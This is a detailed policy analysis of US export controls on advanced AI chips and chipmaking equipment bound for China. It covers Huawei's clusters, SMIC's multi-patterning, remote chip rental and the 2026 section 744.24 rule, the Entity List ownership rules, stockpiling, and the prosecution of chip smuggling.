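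Huawei's clusters provide the best recent evidence on networking. They use Chinese chips, so they do not exploit a gap in the limits on American ones, but Huawei has had to solve the same problem of making up for weaker chips. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site IT168, describes a Huawei system that can join up to 8,192 chips so that they work like one computer. It says Chinese chips may be eight to ten years behind Nvidia's on some measures and presents the cluster as a way to compensate.

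The version on display had 1,024 chips and a stated speed of a million trillion 8-bit operations a second. If that speed is for all 1,024 chips, each has a TPP of about 7,800, half that of an H100. Each cabinet holds 64 chips, linked by electrical connections. Huawei uses optical connections between cabinets because electrical signals at these data rates become unreliable after about a metre.

Converting signals into light and back takes power. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports on a planned system of 4,096 newer chips that would otherwise need 40,000 optical modules, almost ten per chip. Huawei says 5,500 of its new units can replace those modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. That saving is about 134 watts per chip, a third of what an entire H20 draws, and it is only part of the power used for networking.

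Failures are another drawback of larger clusters. According to the IT168 article, Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 chips stopped 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster with 6.7 times as many equally reliable chips would stop about every 28 minutes. Engineers can reduce the disruption by saving progress often and routing work around broken parts. Huawei says its new system will be available 99.8 per cent of the time.

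Customers seem willing to accept these drawbacks. TechNode reports that Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 clusters of an earlier chip, the Ascend 910C. Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei chips. Foreign customers have been able to rent Ascend 950 clusters since 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

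The disadvantage may also be shrinking. Huawei says the planned system will perform 8 million trillion 8-bit operations a second, which works out to a TPP of about 15,600 per chip. That is close to the H100's, though Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022 and Huawei plans to release the new chips in 2027.

### Chipmaking: multi-patterning at SMIC

Huawei could make AI chips in China partly because of a gap in the controls on chipmaking. These controls cover the production of logic chips at a "technology node" of 16/14 nanometres or less, according to *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), a summary by the law firm Covington. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Smaller numbers mean newer generations, but they no longer correspond to the size of any part of the chip.

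SMIC's 7-nanometre processor for Huawei's 2023 phone was well past that limit. The limit on the product was clear enough, but regulators had misjudged which machines could make such a chip.

Chip factories print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. The finest pattern they can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of the light:

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

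The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k depends on how good the process is, with a theoretical minimum of 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 1.35. With a k of 0.28, the half-pitch is 40 nanometres, so the lines can be no closer than 80 nanometres apart. The finest wiring in a 7-nanometre chip needs a spacing of roughly 40 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light of 13.5 nanometres, can print this in one exposure, but SMIC had none.

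SMIC instead used multi-patterning, which builds a fine pattern from several coarser ones. In the simplest form, the factory prints every other line at a spacing of 80 nanometres, then shifts the pattern by 40 nanometres and prints the lines in between. Each exposure is within the machine's limits, but the finished pattern is twice as fine as either exposure alone.

Each extra exposure takes time and has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres. Suppose 99.5 per cent of chips survive each exposure and a design has ten very fine layers. Then 95 per cent of chips survive all ten layers with one exposure per layer, and 86 per cent with three. Multi-patterning therefore makes chips more expensive and reduces a factory's output, but a government willing to pay for domestic production can tolerate that.

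The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had already used the technique for its own early 7-nanometre chips, as CSIS notes, which makes the oversight harder to excuse. Relying on keeping EUV machines out of China meant rating the older machines by what they could print in a single exposure.

Governments tried to close this gap by restricting more equipment. In March 2023, before Huawei released its phone, the Netherlands agreed to control the most advanced DUV machines and tools useful for multi-patterning. In 2024, BIS created a new export control entry for equipment that factories use for both older and advanced chips. These measures limit new purchases, but SMIC keeps the machines it already has. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* also lists certain chipmaking equipment among the products that American firms may still sell to China.

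In November 2023 Patel and colleagues wrote that several large Chinese cloud companies were buying Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip that SMIC made with its 7-nanometre process. They placed the chip's performance between that of the A100 and that of the H100.

### Whether a fixed measure can last

Designing chips to the limit was worthwhile for Nvidia even if a product was legal for only a year or two. Rhodium Group read the 2023 rule as a warning to chip designers not to make a powerful chip for China, because "the rules will catch up". The rules took about a year to catch up with the A800 and H800. IFP says that the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months, long enough for DeepSeek to buy the chips it needed. Chinese companies had acquired around a million H20s before the government intervened in 2025.

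When a limit is published, designers know exactly what they have to give up, and they will choose whatever their customers need least. They gave up link speed in 2022 and arithmetic speed a year later. BIS could make this harder by requiring a licence for any chip that is fast in arithmetic, memory or links, rather than only for chips that meet several conditions together. But that rule would cover more products with little connection to advanced AI. BIS already had to exempt many gaming cards from the 2023 limits and asked the public how to draw that line more precisely.

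Changes in AI would still weaken the rule even if no designer tried to avoid it. The H20 became more valuable between 2023 and 2025, though the chip itself did not change, because developers found new uses for inference. A limit on memory bandwidth would suit the way people build models now, but a later technique might depend more on memory capacity. The H20 already has more of that than the H100, with 96 gigabytes compared with 80.

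Fixed limits are still useful. The chips that Nvidia designed to stay within them were worse than the H100 in at least one important respect, and buyers needed more time, electricity or chips to make up the difference. IFP is highly critical of how the government has run the controls, but thinks that Chinese companies would have progressed much faster with full access to American chips. It quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem has been "bans on shipments of advanced chips", not money. The limits seem to have slowed training more than inference.

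John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has suggested replacing fixed American limits with a moving one. According to Tom's Hardware, he wants the permitted level to stay just ahead of what Chinese companies can make themselves, so that Nvidia could compete without giving China anything much better. Tom's Hardware cautions that the Chinese military may not need mass-produced chips and could rely on hardware built in small numbers, which outsiders would find harder to assess.

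BIS would also have to choose which property of a chip a moving limit measures. If the limit were based on arithmetic performance, Nvidia could sell the H20 freely, because it is well behind Huawei's Ascend 950. But IFP found in 2025 that the H20 was far more powerful for inference than any non-American chip on sale in China, so a limit based on inference performance would have required BIS to block its sale.

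## Legal workarounds: using restricted chips remotely

Chinese companies could rent restricted chips instead of settling for weaker ones. Until November 2026, a company in Beijing could generally train a model on H100s in someone else's data centre abroad without anyone needing a licence for the service, although selling the same chips to that company required one.

### Why renting was not an export

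The EAR apply to items, and a chip stays where it is when a company rents time on it. The customer sends data and a program to the data centre and receives the results. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Wiley, BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity in this way was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Similarly, BIS held that a foreign customer could use a program on an American server without an export taking place if the customer couldn't download it or receive its code.

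BIS adopted this position three years before AlexNet, when few people rented computers to train AI. A chip's value to an AI developer lies mostly in the calculations it performs, and training produces the same model whether the chip is in Beijing or Jakarta.

Using rented chips to train AI for certain military or intelligence purposes already required a licence, according to 황 (2026) in *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24. But there was no general licence requirement for ordinary commercial training.

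Owning chips abroad was much harder because of the 2023 licence requirement for buyers with a Chinese headquarters or parent. After some exporters asked, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it was still enforcing this requirement. Under the guidance, bona fide data-centre operators did not have to stop using or servicing the chips they already had. But a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) kept the presumption of denial for exports to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. A Chinese company that wanted restricted chips in Malaysia therefore had a strong reason to let somebody else own them.

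### How Chinese companies rented chips

Small users could rent restricted chips from an American cloud company. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon Web Services account to use servers with A100s and H100s. It bought the access through a Chinese intermediary, Yunda Technology. At an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, the 200,000 yuan would pay for one eight-chip server for about five weeks. Reuters found the purchase in public tender documents, so the university evidently saw no need to hide it.

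Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports that the Commerce Department has let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in the United States under both the Biden and Trump administrations.

Larger users have often gone to South-East Asia, where fairly cheap land and electricity attracted data centres, especially to Malaysia. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips for about $100 million and was installing them in Jakarta for INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. Each rack holds 72 chips, so the order totalled about 2,300, with the arithmetic capacity of 5,800 H100s. INF Tech could not easily have bought those chips itself in any country.

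Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were also training models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report from November 2025 cited in 황 (2026), *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*. 황 (2026) also describes DayOne, a Singapore data-centre company that is expanding in the Malaysian state of Johor. DayOne earned 69 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters believes is ByteDance, though this share doesn't show how many chips the customer uses. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips, also sells computing power to Chinese firms.

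Some companies send their own staff abroad to train models on rented chips. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, or about 2,400 chips if each server had the usual eight. The engineers planned to train a model there and take it home. Carrying this much data on hard drives makes sense because sending a single petabyte at one gigabit a second takes about three months. No US chip rule applied to the drives, which carried Chinese data out of China.

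### Section 744.24: the rule on remote access

In November 2026 the US government restricted these arrangements by adding section 744.24 to the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

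Under the rule, anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule doesn't declare that renting is itself an export, so Wiley describes it as narrowing BIS's old position without entirely overturning it.

Whoever moves the chips or changes their use must apply for the licence, such as a server manufacturer shipping to a data centre or an operator moving chips from one country to another. The Chinese customer doesn't have to apply.

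According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers chips in the 3A090 entry, computers that contain them (4A090), and related software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Foreign-made products with only a small share of American parts are normally exempt from export controls, but that exemption does not apply here, so a covered American chip remains covered after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

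The rule covers a customer if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is covered because of its parent, and a Shanghai company with an American parent is covered because of its own headquarters. The rule applies to both direct and indirect access, so it also covers a Chinese company that gets its computing power through a third party, as 박 (2026) points out in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*.

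The requirement applies only if the person making the transaction has "knowledge" of the intended use at that time, a term the EAR defines broadly. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

Computing power counts as "significant" if the chips' TPP scores add up to more than 12,000,000. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so up to 757 of them stay under the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 does about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second on dense data, which gives it a TPP of 36,000.

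| Chip | TPP | Most chips allowed without a licence under section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB200 (per chip) | 40,000 | 300 |

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. That is about 15,800 TPP per chip, which again puts the new threshold at about 760 such chips. The Jakarta order totals about 92 million TPP, more than seven times the threshold.

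The threshold is low compared with the clusters that train the most advanced models, but it still allows substantial training runs. According to DeepSeek, the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. A cluster of 757 H100s could do the same run in about five months if it were equally efficient.

**Linked data centres.** The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. According to Morrison Foerster, sites are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by splitting one large cluster across three buildings connected by fast cables. The firm suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

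**Later changes of use.** Suppose an operator in Norway buys 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to a company in Hangzhou and 400 to a Norwegian bank. The Chinese share has a TPP of 9.5 million, so this section requires no licence. A year later the bank gives up 200 of its chips and the Hangzhou company rents them. The Chinese share now has a TPP of 12.7 million, and the operator needs a licence even though no chip has moved. The requirement applies even if the operator had no part in the original export.

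**Recommender systems.** The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which BIS says don't pose the same threat to national security.

Data centres that were supplying Chinese companies above the threshold before the rule's publication have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for operators that need more American chips every year, but weaker for those that already have all the chips they want. Goods already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions.

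BIS will review applications case by case. A Chinese company that wants to rent a large cluster abroad therefore has a better chance of approval than one that wants to buy it, because the buyer still faces a presumption of denial.

### Where the new rule may fail

The clearest gap is for data centres in the United States. The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and sending a chip from an American warehouse to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. BIS describes it as a control on "overseas data centers". So a Chinese company that loses its servers in Malaysia could, at least under section 744.24, rent similar ones in Virginia. The US government can monitor an American operator more closely than a Malaysian one, but the customer gets the same computing power. Congress could close the gap by making remote access itself subject to export controls, as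 a bill that the House passed in January 2026 aims to do.

Weaker chips are a second gap. The H20 is outside the 3A090 entry, so the new control doesn't appear to limit how many H20s a Chinese company can rent abroad for inference.

The threshold also applies to a data centre or a linked group, not to a customer's total. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators and stay below 12 million at every site, while having about as many chips as DeepSeek says it used. This would work very well for tasks such as answering users' questions or generating training data, because the chips don't need to communicate with chips at other sites.

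Splitting a single training run is harder, because the chips have to keep exchanging corrections. But in 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind used a method called DiLoCo to train a language model across eight separate groups of chips with 500 times less communication than usual, though the models in that experiment were small. If a customer connected its rented sites this way, they might count as linked data centres under the rule. But if the sites belonged to different companies, each operator would see only its own share and might not know about the rest.

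BIS also does not make it entirely clear how to count several customers at one site. Its introduction to the rule refers in one place to supplying "companies" from the restricted countries and in another to "an entity". If the threshold applied to each customer separately, ten unrelated Chinese companies could each rent 700 H100s in the same building. Morrison Foerster's summary uses the plural, and a cautious operator would count all its Chinese customers together. The law firm says the threshold and the counting method are key issues for companies to raise in the public consultation, which runs until 19 January 2027.

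The exception for recommender systems is difficult to police because the same chips can recommend videos and train chatbots. ByteDance, which does both, could rent several thousand chips for TikTok's recommendations and use some of them for a language model when fewer people are online. That change of use could require a licence, but the operator would first have to notice it. The operator can see how much power the servers draw and how much data they exchange, which may be enough to tell training from ordinary recommendation work. Without access to the customer's software, it would be much harder to tell whether the model being trained is a recommender or a language model.

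Resellers pose a different problem, because the text of the rule already covers them. If an operator rents 1,000 H100s to a Singapore company that passes all of the capacity to a customer in Shenzhen, the customer has indirect access, and the operator needs a licence if it knows or should suspect this. If the reseller has lied convincingly, the operator probably lacks knowledge, but anyone who deceived it to avoid the licence has moved from a legal workaround to illicit evasion. Shenzhen University's purchase through Yunda shows that resellers were part of this market before anyone had a legal reason to use them for concealment.

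The ultimate-parent test has a similar weakness. The Wall Street Journal reported that the employer of the engineers with the hard drives worked through a company registered in Malaysia, which had three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. An operator that checked only the local registration would have found no link to China. BIS now expects checks to go further up the ownership chain, but many offshore registries don't publish owners' names.

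Dispersed ownership can also put a company outside the test, even if no one hides who the owners are. If five Chinese investors each own a fifth of a company that really is run from Singapore, the company may have no Chinese parent. The operator's investigation should reveal the investors, but Chinese ownership does not by itself create a licence requirement. A founder could also move a company's headquarters out of China to avoid the test, and officials would then have to decide whether the move was genuine.

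### Renting compared with owning

There is a reasonable case that renting chips is safer than owning them, which would make some of these gaps matter less. Once a Chinese company has H100s in Shenzhen, the United States can't see how they are used and can't get them back. If the company rents the same chips in Norway, the operator knows how many it uses and for how long, and can shut off its access within minutes. The company also can't resell the chips or hand them to a military laboratory. Renting keeps Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, and the revenue goes to companies that want to stay on good terms with the US government.

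These advantages depend on someone monitoring who uses the chips. For most of the period since 2022, BIS had no general system for finding out who was renting chips in foreign data centres. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the new rule requires overseas data centres serving companies from the restricted countries to identify their end users. Even under this rule, the operator has a financial reason not to check its customers too closely. A company in DayOne's position would lose more than two-thirds of its revenue by cutting off its largest customer, and in October 2026 DayOne obtained about $3.67 billion of additional financing for its Johor expansion.

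The main objection is that the customer keeps whatever it has trained, so ending the contract afterwards only prevents it from training more models there. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they fit on a single hard drive, and sending them at one gigabit a second takes about an hour and a half. Michael Lawler, the New York Republican who introduced the House bill, told Congress that cloud access gives China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls.

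This objection is strongest for training. Inference requires computing for every answer, so an operator that cuts off access stops the service at once. But a Chinese company can train a model on rented Blackwell chips abroad and then run it at home on H20s or Huawei chips. The company needs the best hardware only for training, and cutting off its access afterwards achieves little because it already has the model.

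BIS could try to keep the trained model inside the data centre. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* says that the January 2026 rule on licensed sales requires exporters to give BIS lists of intended remote users from China and certain other countries, and to verify restrictions, including limits on transferring model weights. BIS could put the same conditions in licences under section 744.24. An operator could enforce the limits on weights by capping the data that leaves the building, since a chatbot's written answers use very little bandwidth. This would suit customers who only want to run a model, but would be much less attractive to those who rent chips to get a model they can take home, as many of the largest customers probably do.

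Blocking remote access also has drawbacks, including for the host countries. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that the new restrictions would reduce demand for AI computing at existing and planned data centres in South-East Asia, with Malaysia likely to be among the worst affected. Huawei now rents out its Ascend 950 clusters abroad, which gives Chinese customers an alternative. Huawei may be good enough for a customer that needs only a modest amount of computing, and the United States would then lose both the revenue and the ability to see what the customer was doing. The case for restricting access to American chips is stronger for companies trying to train leading models, because Huawei's chips are a poorer substitute for that work.

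## Legal workarounds: unlisted companies, offshore factories and early buying

A Chinese company that rents chips abroad still depends on American hardware. Huawei has tried to avoid this by making its own AI chips, but it needs memory and chipmaking equipment that China largely has to import. Suppliers could lawfully sell much of this because the rules did not cover the buyer's affiliates or machines built outside the United States, or had not yet taken effect.

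### Ownership: companies that the list did not name

Until September 2025, an Entity List entry covered the company it named and any branch that was legally part of it, but not a subsidiary with its own legal identity. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) feared that listed companies would respond by creating new companies, and it repeatedly had to add affiliates by name. Each addition needs a majority vote of a committee drawn from several government departments.

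This gap mattered mainly for equipment and parts that most Chinese companies could buy freely but listed ones could not. The most advanced AI chips needed a licence for any buyer in China, so the gap made little difference to them.

In December 2022 BIS listed PXW, a Shenzhen chipmaker with close links to Huawei, because of the risk that it would pass goods to a listed company. Three similar firms stayed off the list: SwaySure, which makes memory chips, Pengxinxu (also known as PXT), and Si'En in Qingdao. Their links to Huawei were already public. According to the South China Morning Post's *US said to weigh sanctions against Huawei’s secretive Chinese semiconductor supply network*, an American industry group had already identified most of the plants under consideration for sanctions as Huawei's, in a presentation that Bloomberg reported in 2023. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2024)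 complained in October 2024 that all three firms were still unlisted and that former Huawei executives ran SwaySure.

The Bureau of Industry and Security listed them in December 2024, two years after it listed PXW. Its *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) cites a significant risk that they would help Huawei produce advanced chips.

Before then, a supplier could sell to them without a licence if the item didn't otherwise need one and the supplier didn't know that it would end up with Huawei or in an advanced chip plant. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation of the five largest equipment makers by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that Lam Research "may have shifted some sales" from restricted companies to newer substitutes between 2023 and 2024. The committee did not allege that Lam or any other equipment maker had broken the law. The sales figures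 are also weak evidence of intent, since new factories buy a lot of equipment whoever backs them.

**The 50 percent rule.** On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to any foreign company in which listed companies own at least half, directly or indirectly. It borrowed the standard from the Treasury Department, which has long applied it to financial sanctions. BIS adds together the stakes held by different listed companies, and it treats a company covered by the rule as listed when assessing the companies it owns.

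| Company | Owners | Covered by the 50 percent rule? |
|---|---|---|
| C | Listed company A has 35%, listed company B has 15% | Yes |
| D | C has 50%, unlisted investors have the rest | Yes |
| E | Listed company A has 49%, unlisted investors have the rest | No, but the stake is a red flag |
| F | An unlisted state fund has 100% and also owns a listed company | No |

A and B together have only a quarter of the economic interest in D, but the rule still covers D. If D's listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply to D.

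The last row matters most for Huawei. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, report that a Shenzhen state investment group wholly owns PXW, SwaySure and Pengxinxu, and that a Qingdao government body oversees Si'En. They also cite a Bloomberg report that Huawei had invested in the Shenzhen firms, but don't give the size of any stake. If the state bodies are the owners, the 50 percent rule would not have covered SwaySure, Pengxinxu or Si'En unless BIS had listed the owners too. PXW's listing would not have helped, because restrictions pass from an owner to its subsidiaries but not to sister companies. BIS can still list such firms individually, as it did in 2024.

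For exporters, the main burden of the rule is finding out who owns their customers. The Entity List has about 3,400 entries, roughly 1,100 of them Chinese, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*. WireScreen, a company that sells ownership data, counted more than 20,000 businesses affected by the rule, including some that had closed. Yet the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that suspending it for a year would reduce licence applications by only 245. Exporters therefore spend most of their effort checking customers they turn out not to need a licence for, or deciding not to sell to them.

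Mistakes are also riskier than under an end-use control, because BIS can penalise a seller who didn't know that listed companies owned half of a customer. A seller who knows that a listed company has a stake but doesn't know its size must find out, obtain a licence or find an exception that applies. Some of this burden falls on allies. Kharon, another firm that researches ownership, found hundreds of affected subsidiaries, including in the European Union, Britain, Japan and Singapore.

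The rule was in force for only six weeks, and a temporary licence allowed some of the affected sales during that time. According to Mondaq, the Trump administration announced on 1 November 2025 that it would suspend the rule as part of a trade deal with China. The suspension began on 10 November, and the rule was due to return automatically a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed its return until 10 January 2027.

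China announced a two-month extension of its own on the day the American one took effect. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that it covers waivers from Chinese export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. *China extends pause on US tariffs* (Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, links China's trade concessions that day to the American extension. The United States has in effect accepted a gap in its Entity List in return for Chinese trade concessions.

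In December 2026, a legally separate subsidiary of a listed company is again outside the list unless BIS has named it, and it has a reason to buy what it can before 10 January.

### Place of production: equipment built abroad

The 2022 rules covered chipmaking equipment from American factories much more fully than equipment from factories abroad. CSIS explains that a toolmaker could lawfully supply an advanced chip plant in China with a machine from an overseas factory even if it could not have sent the same machine from the United States. The customer could even be on the Entity List, but no "US persons" (American citizens, residents or companies) could take part in making, selling, installing or servicing the machine.

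These sales were lawful because a machine built abroad with few controlled American parts was subject to the EAR only if a version of the foreign direct product rule covered it, and none did at the time. The condition about US persons made the route easier for Japanese and Dutch companies than for American ones, whose engineers and managers were often American.

In December 2024 BIS added new versions of the foreign direct product rule. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* explains that they cover foreign-made equipment containing any amount of "U.S.-origin integrated circuits", and that a chip counts as American if American machines helped to make it. An etching machine built in South Korea can therefore fall under US jurisdiction because its controller contains one chip that TSMC made in Taiwan with tools from Applied Materials. Since almost every chip factory uses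 some American equipment, CSIS concludes that the definition covers effectively all chips.

One version applies to specified equipment for China and certain other countries. Another covers a wider range of equipment for 16 companies whose list entries are marked "Footnote 5". SwaySure, Pengxinxu and Si'En are among them, so BIS closed the ownership gap and the production gap for these firms at the same time.

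However, BIS exempted equipment exported from Japan, the Netherlands and several other allied countries. CSIS describes such exemptions as an incentive for allies to adopt matching controls, and says that Japan and the Netherlands already had "equivalent restrictions". Their restrictions match the American ones more closely on machines than on particular buyers. CSIS's study of allied law finds that EU countries have no general equivalent of the Entity List, and that Japan's list of restricted users covers only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. A Dutch or Japanese company could therefore still sell a Chinese chipmaker many machines that its American competitors could not.

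The House committee found that Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five toolmakers in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. It also found that foreign toolmakers had greatly increased their sales to restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened its controls on American toolmakers. In the first months of 2025, after the new rule took effect, those foreign sales fell only slightly compared with the previous year. That period is too short to judge the rule by, but the small drop doesn't suggest that the rule had closed the gap.

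Extending the rule to the exempt countries would be expensive for them. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) reports that China provided up to 44 per cent of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024 and 36 per cent of ASML's. It also provided 36 per cent of Applied Materials' revenue, so American suppliers have a lot to lose as well. Most of this trade is in equipment that the rules still allow, so a country-wide ban like the one the committee recommends would threaten much more of it than the 2024 rule did. The committee reports that some toolmakers acknowledged they don't need the Chinese market for long-term growth.

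The controls also create diplomatic problems. The United States is claiming authority over a sale between two foreign companies because of a component that may have cost a few dollars. Allies that cooperate risk retaliation from China, whose ambassador to the Netherlands warned that Dutch alignment with the American controls "will not be without consequences".

**The wafer bridge.** The equipment rules left another gap because the end-use control applies to individual facilities. A seller needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary, if it knows the item will help make chips at a Chinese facility that produces advanced ones. Facilities that make only older chips are outside this control. Because an overhead track connected SMIC's two plants, a machine sold to the plant for older chips could work on wafers from the advanced one.

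SMIC has been on the Entity List since 2020, but the House committee reports that BIS gave it a permissive licensing policy and kept approving equipment exports. Sales to the plant that makes older chips could therefore be lawful if the supplier had any required licence and didn't know that its machine would process advanced wafers.

BIS responded in December 2024 by adding red flag 27. CSIS describes it as ensuring that no covered sales go to plants physically connected to an advanced one, but a red flag does not itself prohibit a sale. Still, a seller that goes ahead without resolving the doubt will find it hard to deny knowledge later.

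SMIC could also remove the bridge and truck wafers between the buildings in sealed containers. This would be slower, but no physical connection would remain to trigger the flag. Exporters now have to learn the layout of a customer's site as well as its name, and they may lose the chance to sell to plants whose output is entirely legal.

### Time: buying before the rule applies

Stockpiling is lawful because an export's legality depends on its date, and buyers can keep whatever they import before a rule takes effect. They need some warning, which they can get from a leak, a public threat or the delay between a rule's publication and its effective date.

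High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the 2022 controls, equal in arithmetic performance to roughly 3,200 H100s. CSIS reports that DeepSeek trained the model it released in May 2024 on stockpiled A100s, but DeepSeek's paper on that model describes a cluster of H800s. Companies could lawfully keep chips they had bought before the controls, though High-Flyer may have bought its A100s because it needed them, not because it expected restrictions.

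Later purchases were more clearly a response to expected controls. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion of Nvidia chips, about 100,000 A800s, for delivery that year and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for delivery in 2024. The A800s alone would perform about as many operations per second as 31,500 H100s.

But ordering early works only if the chips ship before new controls take effect. BIS published its new limits in October 2023 with 30 days' notice, but six days later it told Nvidia to apply them at once. Under the new limits, A800s due for delivery in 2024 needed a licence. Similarly, Nvidia had not yet shipped some of the H20s that Chinese companies had on order when the US government intervened in April 2025.

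Stockpiling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was probably more useful to Huawei, because it could combine the memory with processors that it obtained later. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had accumulated 13 million stacks, mostly before the December 2024 controls. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile could supply about 1.6 million chips. Unlike finished chips, however, the memory is used up as Huawei builds with it.

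Nobody has a comparable count for equipment. The $15 billion rise in China's annual purchases between 2022 and 2024 includes machines for factories that were expanding anyway. Stockpiled machines are less secure than stockpiled chips because chipmakers rely on the toolmakers for maintenance, which the United States can restrict after the sale. A machine can still run for some time without that service.

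BIS's main remedy for early buying is to give less notice, which hurts exporters. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion in 2025 for H20 stock and supply commitments after the government restricted the chip without warning. Companies also lose the chance to point out mistakes in a rule before it binds them. BIS has sometimes given more notice, as when it announced the Footnote 5 controls on 2 December 2024 and gave companies until 31 December to comply.

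Equipment controls are the hardest to impose at short notice because they need other countries' cooperation. Washington has to negotiate with the Dutch and Japanese governments if it wants their companies to stop selling too, and buyers can learn of the talks months before any rule is issued. The House committee complained in October 2024 that "drawn-out negotiations" had let Huawei continue to stockpile equipment. Acting alone would have given Huawei less time to stockpile, but the company could then have kept buying from Japan and the Netherlands after the American rule took effect.

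## Illicit evasion: how restricted chips reach China

A Chinese company that didn't stockpile in time can still rent restricted chips abroad or settle for weaker ones. To get restricted chips into China, it needs a licence or someone willing to break the law. Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have charged more than twenty people with illegally moving, or trying to move, chips or servers to China.

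### What makes a shipment a crime

To convict someone of illegally exporting a chip, prosecutors must prove that the shipment needed a licence, that nobody had one, and that the defendant knew what was happening. In *Nvidia Chips, China, and What Prosecutors Have to Prove*, Charles (2026), a former export-control prosecutor, also asks which regulations applied at the time.

It is usually easy to prove that an export needed a licence and didn't have one. Nvidia publishes the figures needed to calculate a chip's total processing performance (TPP), and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knows which licences it has granted. Proving knowledge is harder, because a criminal conviction under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) requires a wilful violation. Courts generally take this to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, but not necessarily which regulation it broke.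 Morrison Foerster notes that the Justice Department pursues cases with evidence of wilful or knowing misconduct, while BIS handles civil cases.

False paperwork may get chips past a check, but it can later help prosecutors show what the sender knew. An exporter who describes an H100 accurately may have honestly misread the licence rules, but one who labels it an "adapter module" is unlikely to have done so by mistake.

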